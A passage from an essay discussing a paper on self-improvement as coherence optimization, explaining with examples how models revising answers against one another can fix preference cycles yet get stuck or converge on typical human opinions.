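Some training methods come closer to reflection by having the model revise its answers in light of its other answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of why such methods can make models more accurate without outside feedback. In the paper, "coherence" means how well a model trained on text can predict the answers in a set from one another.

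In one example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 per cent put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, split evenly among the four combinations. This means 35 per cent put mustard on burgers and 35 per cent put ketchup on fries, so each is more popular than mayonnaise on that food. A model that answers the two questions separately might therefore answer mustard and ketchup, although only 17.5 per cent of people choose that combination. The most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise for both.

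To find such a set of answers, a model starts with any answers, then repeatedly picks one question and answers it again while seeing all its other answers. Qiu and colleagues show that debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and respond to each other, is a version of the same procedure. They compare it to reflective equilibrium, a method used in philosophy.

Choosing the most probable set of answers can repair preference cycles. In Goldstein's example, a model's separate answers formed a cycle of equally strong preferences, so it had no reason to reverse one choice instead of another. But the model gave the ranking A over B over C twice the probability of any of the three other rankings it considered, which is a reason to choose that ranking.

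But the model may never get there. Suppose it starts with C over B over A and reconsiders one comparison at a time. To reach A over B over C, it has to pass through a set of answers to which it gives zero probability, so it always stays among the other three rankings. To prove that the method works, Qiu and colleagues assume that a model can't get stuck like this, and they acknowledge that even then it may take a long time to explore the alternatives. A model's starting point can therefore determine its values, much as the order of comparisons determined how Worsnip's philosopher spent his Saturday.

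This kind of coherence also takes its standard from the training text, and the method doesn't test whether that standard is right. Qiu and colleagues prove that a prior close to the process that produced the data gives the best guarantee of accuracy, and they argue that a model trained on a vast amount of text is the closest available. That is a good reason to trust the method on questions of fact, but on questions of value the method would tend to lead a model to the most typical human set of opinions, whether or not they satisfy the axioms. If a model has learned how people usually answer Allais's two questions, the two answers that best predict each other may be a pair that no utility function fits.
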